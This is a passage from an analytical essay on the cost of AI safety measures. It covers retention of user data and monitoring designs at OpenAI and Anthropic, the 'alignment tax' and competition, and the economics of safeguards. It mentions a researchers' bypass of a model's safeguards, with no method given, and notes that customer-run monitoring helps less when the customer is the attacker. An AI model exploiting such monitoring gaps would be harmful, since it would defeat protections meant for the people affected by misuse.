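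OpenAI did not follow, and said on August 19 that it was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the text. The data can stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

Anthropic announced a similar design on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans it, and any warnings go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic does not charge for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23, enterprise customers could keep their prompts and responses on their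 own servers.

Anthropic's plan kept the 30-day retention period and changed only where the data is stored, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* instead presents the change as the end of the requirement. The new arrangement should still help against stolen passwords and rogue employees, but it would help less if the customer were the attacker, since the customer reviews the warnings.

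The effect of Fable's data retention on Anthropic's revenue is hard to isolate. Mowshowitz notes that the company's prospectus discusses the retention, and he lists it as one reason for slower growth in the third quarter, along with several unpopular Opus models, competition from GPT-6 Astra and possibly the season.

### Will competition make companies cut safety?

The retention dispute is a test of a common argument about AI companies:

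1. Safety measures cost money on every request.
2. Customers move to cheaper competitors.
3. Companies will therefore cut their safety measures.

The second premise has some support. Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, because API customers can easily switch. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". It also reports a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

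One reply is that falling prices soon make up for the cost. If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor f each year, an overhead o delays the day when customers can buy that capability at a given price by

delay in years = ln(1 + o) ÷ ln(f)

The table uses the estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall and, for comparison, a 5-fold fall.

| Overhead | Delay if prices fall 13-fold a year | Delay if prices fall 5-fold a year |
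|---|---|---|
| 24% (Anthropic's classifiers in 2025) | 31 days | 49 days |
| 19% (the highest reported for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner) | 25 days | 39 days |
| 10% | 14 days | 22 days |
| 1% (Anthropic's probe-based design) | 1.4 days | 2.3 days |

These delays are calculated as if the price rises by the same percentage as compute. The real price increase should be smaller, because the price also covers training, staff and profit.

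As the cost of producing answers falls, safeguards do little to hold back access to AI, but they still put a provider at a competitive disadvantage because its rivals' costs fall too. Suppose an answer costs 26 cents to produce without safeguards this year and 2 cents next year. A provider with a 24% overhead pays about 32 cents this year and 2.5 cents next year. The gap shrinks from about 6 cents to half a cent, but the overhead is still 24%. If customers use the lower prices to buy more answers, the provider's total extra cost in dollars may not shrink.

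The size of the added serving cost therefore matters. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure. If half of that went toward serving customers, a 24% overhead would cost about 7% of revenue, and a 1% overhead about 0.3%. The company's adjusted operating margin was 11%. A competitor with a 7-point cost advantage could undercut Anthropic on price, but customers would hardly notice a difference of 0.3 points, since they already choose between models whose cost per correct answer on the 2026 AIME differs almost ninefold.

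Lost sales can easily exceed the cost of extra computation. If a data rule drove away 2% of Anthropic's sales, the company would lose $340 million a quarter, based on third-quarter sales. On the assumption above, a 1% computing overhead costs about $50 million.

An alignment tax matters less when a company uses a model for its own research, because no customers are comparing prices. Leike considers a case in which automated alignment research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget. Even a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

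The companies' behavior so far supports the argument only in part. Anthropic redesigned its filter and reduced the overhead from 24% to about 1%, and its tests don't suggest that the redesigned filter is easier to break. However, competition did temporarily weaken another safeguard, data retention. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready. In the same announcement, it explained that checking each conversation separately and then discarding it isn't enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse.

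Weak safeguards can also be expensive. After the government learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order.

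A safeguard pays for itself if

its cost < reduction in the chance of an incident × loss from the incident

If a model brings in a third of Anthropic's revenue and its users don't move to the company's other models, a 19-day suspension would cost about $1.2 billion in revenue at the third quarter's level of sales. A safeguard with a 1% overhead costs $50 million a quarter, so it would break even if it lowered the chance of such a suspension in that quarter by about 4 percentage points. A safeguard with a 24% overhead costs about $1.2 billion a quarter, so it would have to prevent one suspension every quarter to break even.

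But the loss from an incident is hard to predict. According to Anthropic, the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government's reaction caused the loss, and a company can't easily calculate how much safety spending would have prevented it.

Better safeguards can also reduce legal costs by preventing harm that leads to lawsuits, but the records kept for monitoring create a legal risk of their own. In the copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

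Some customers want more monitoring, as long as they control it, and for them a safeguard can be a reason to buy. Anthropic developed its new system with more than 100 customers, including large banks that already monitor their own staff for misuse and wanted help doing the same for AI agents.

A company has less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the losses, unless a court, regulator or angry customers make the AI company pay. Common rules can help because they impose similar costs on every competitor. In its post on Fable's return, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

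Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This legal status lets its directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but doesn't specify how much profit to give up. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.
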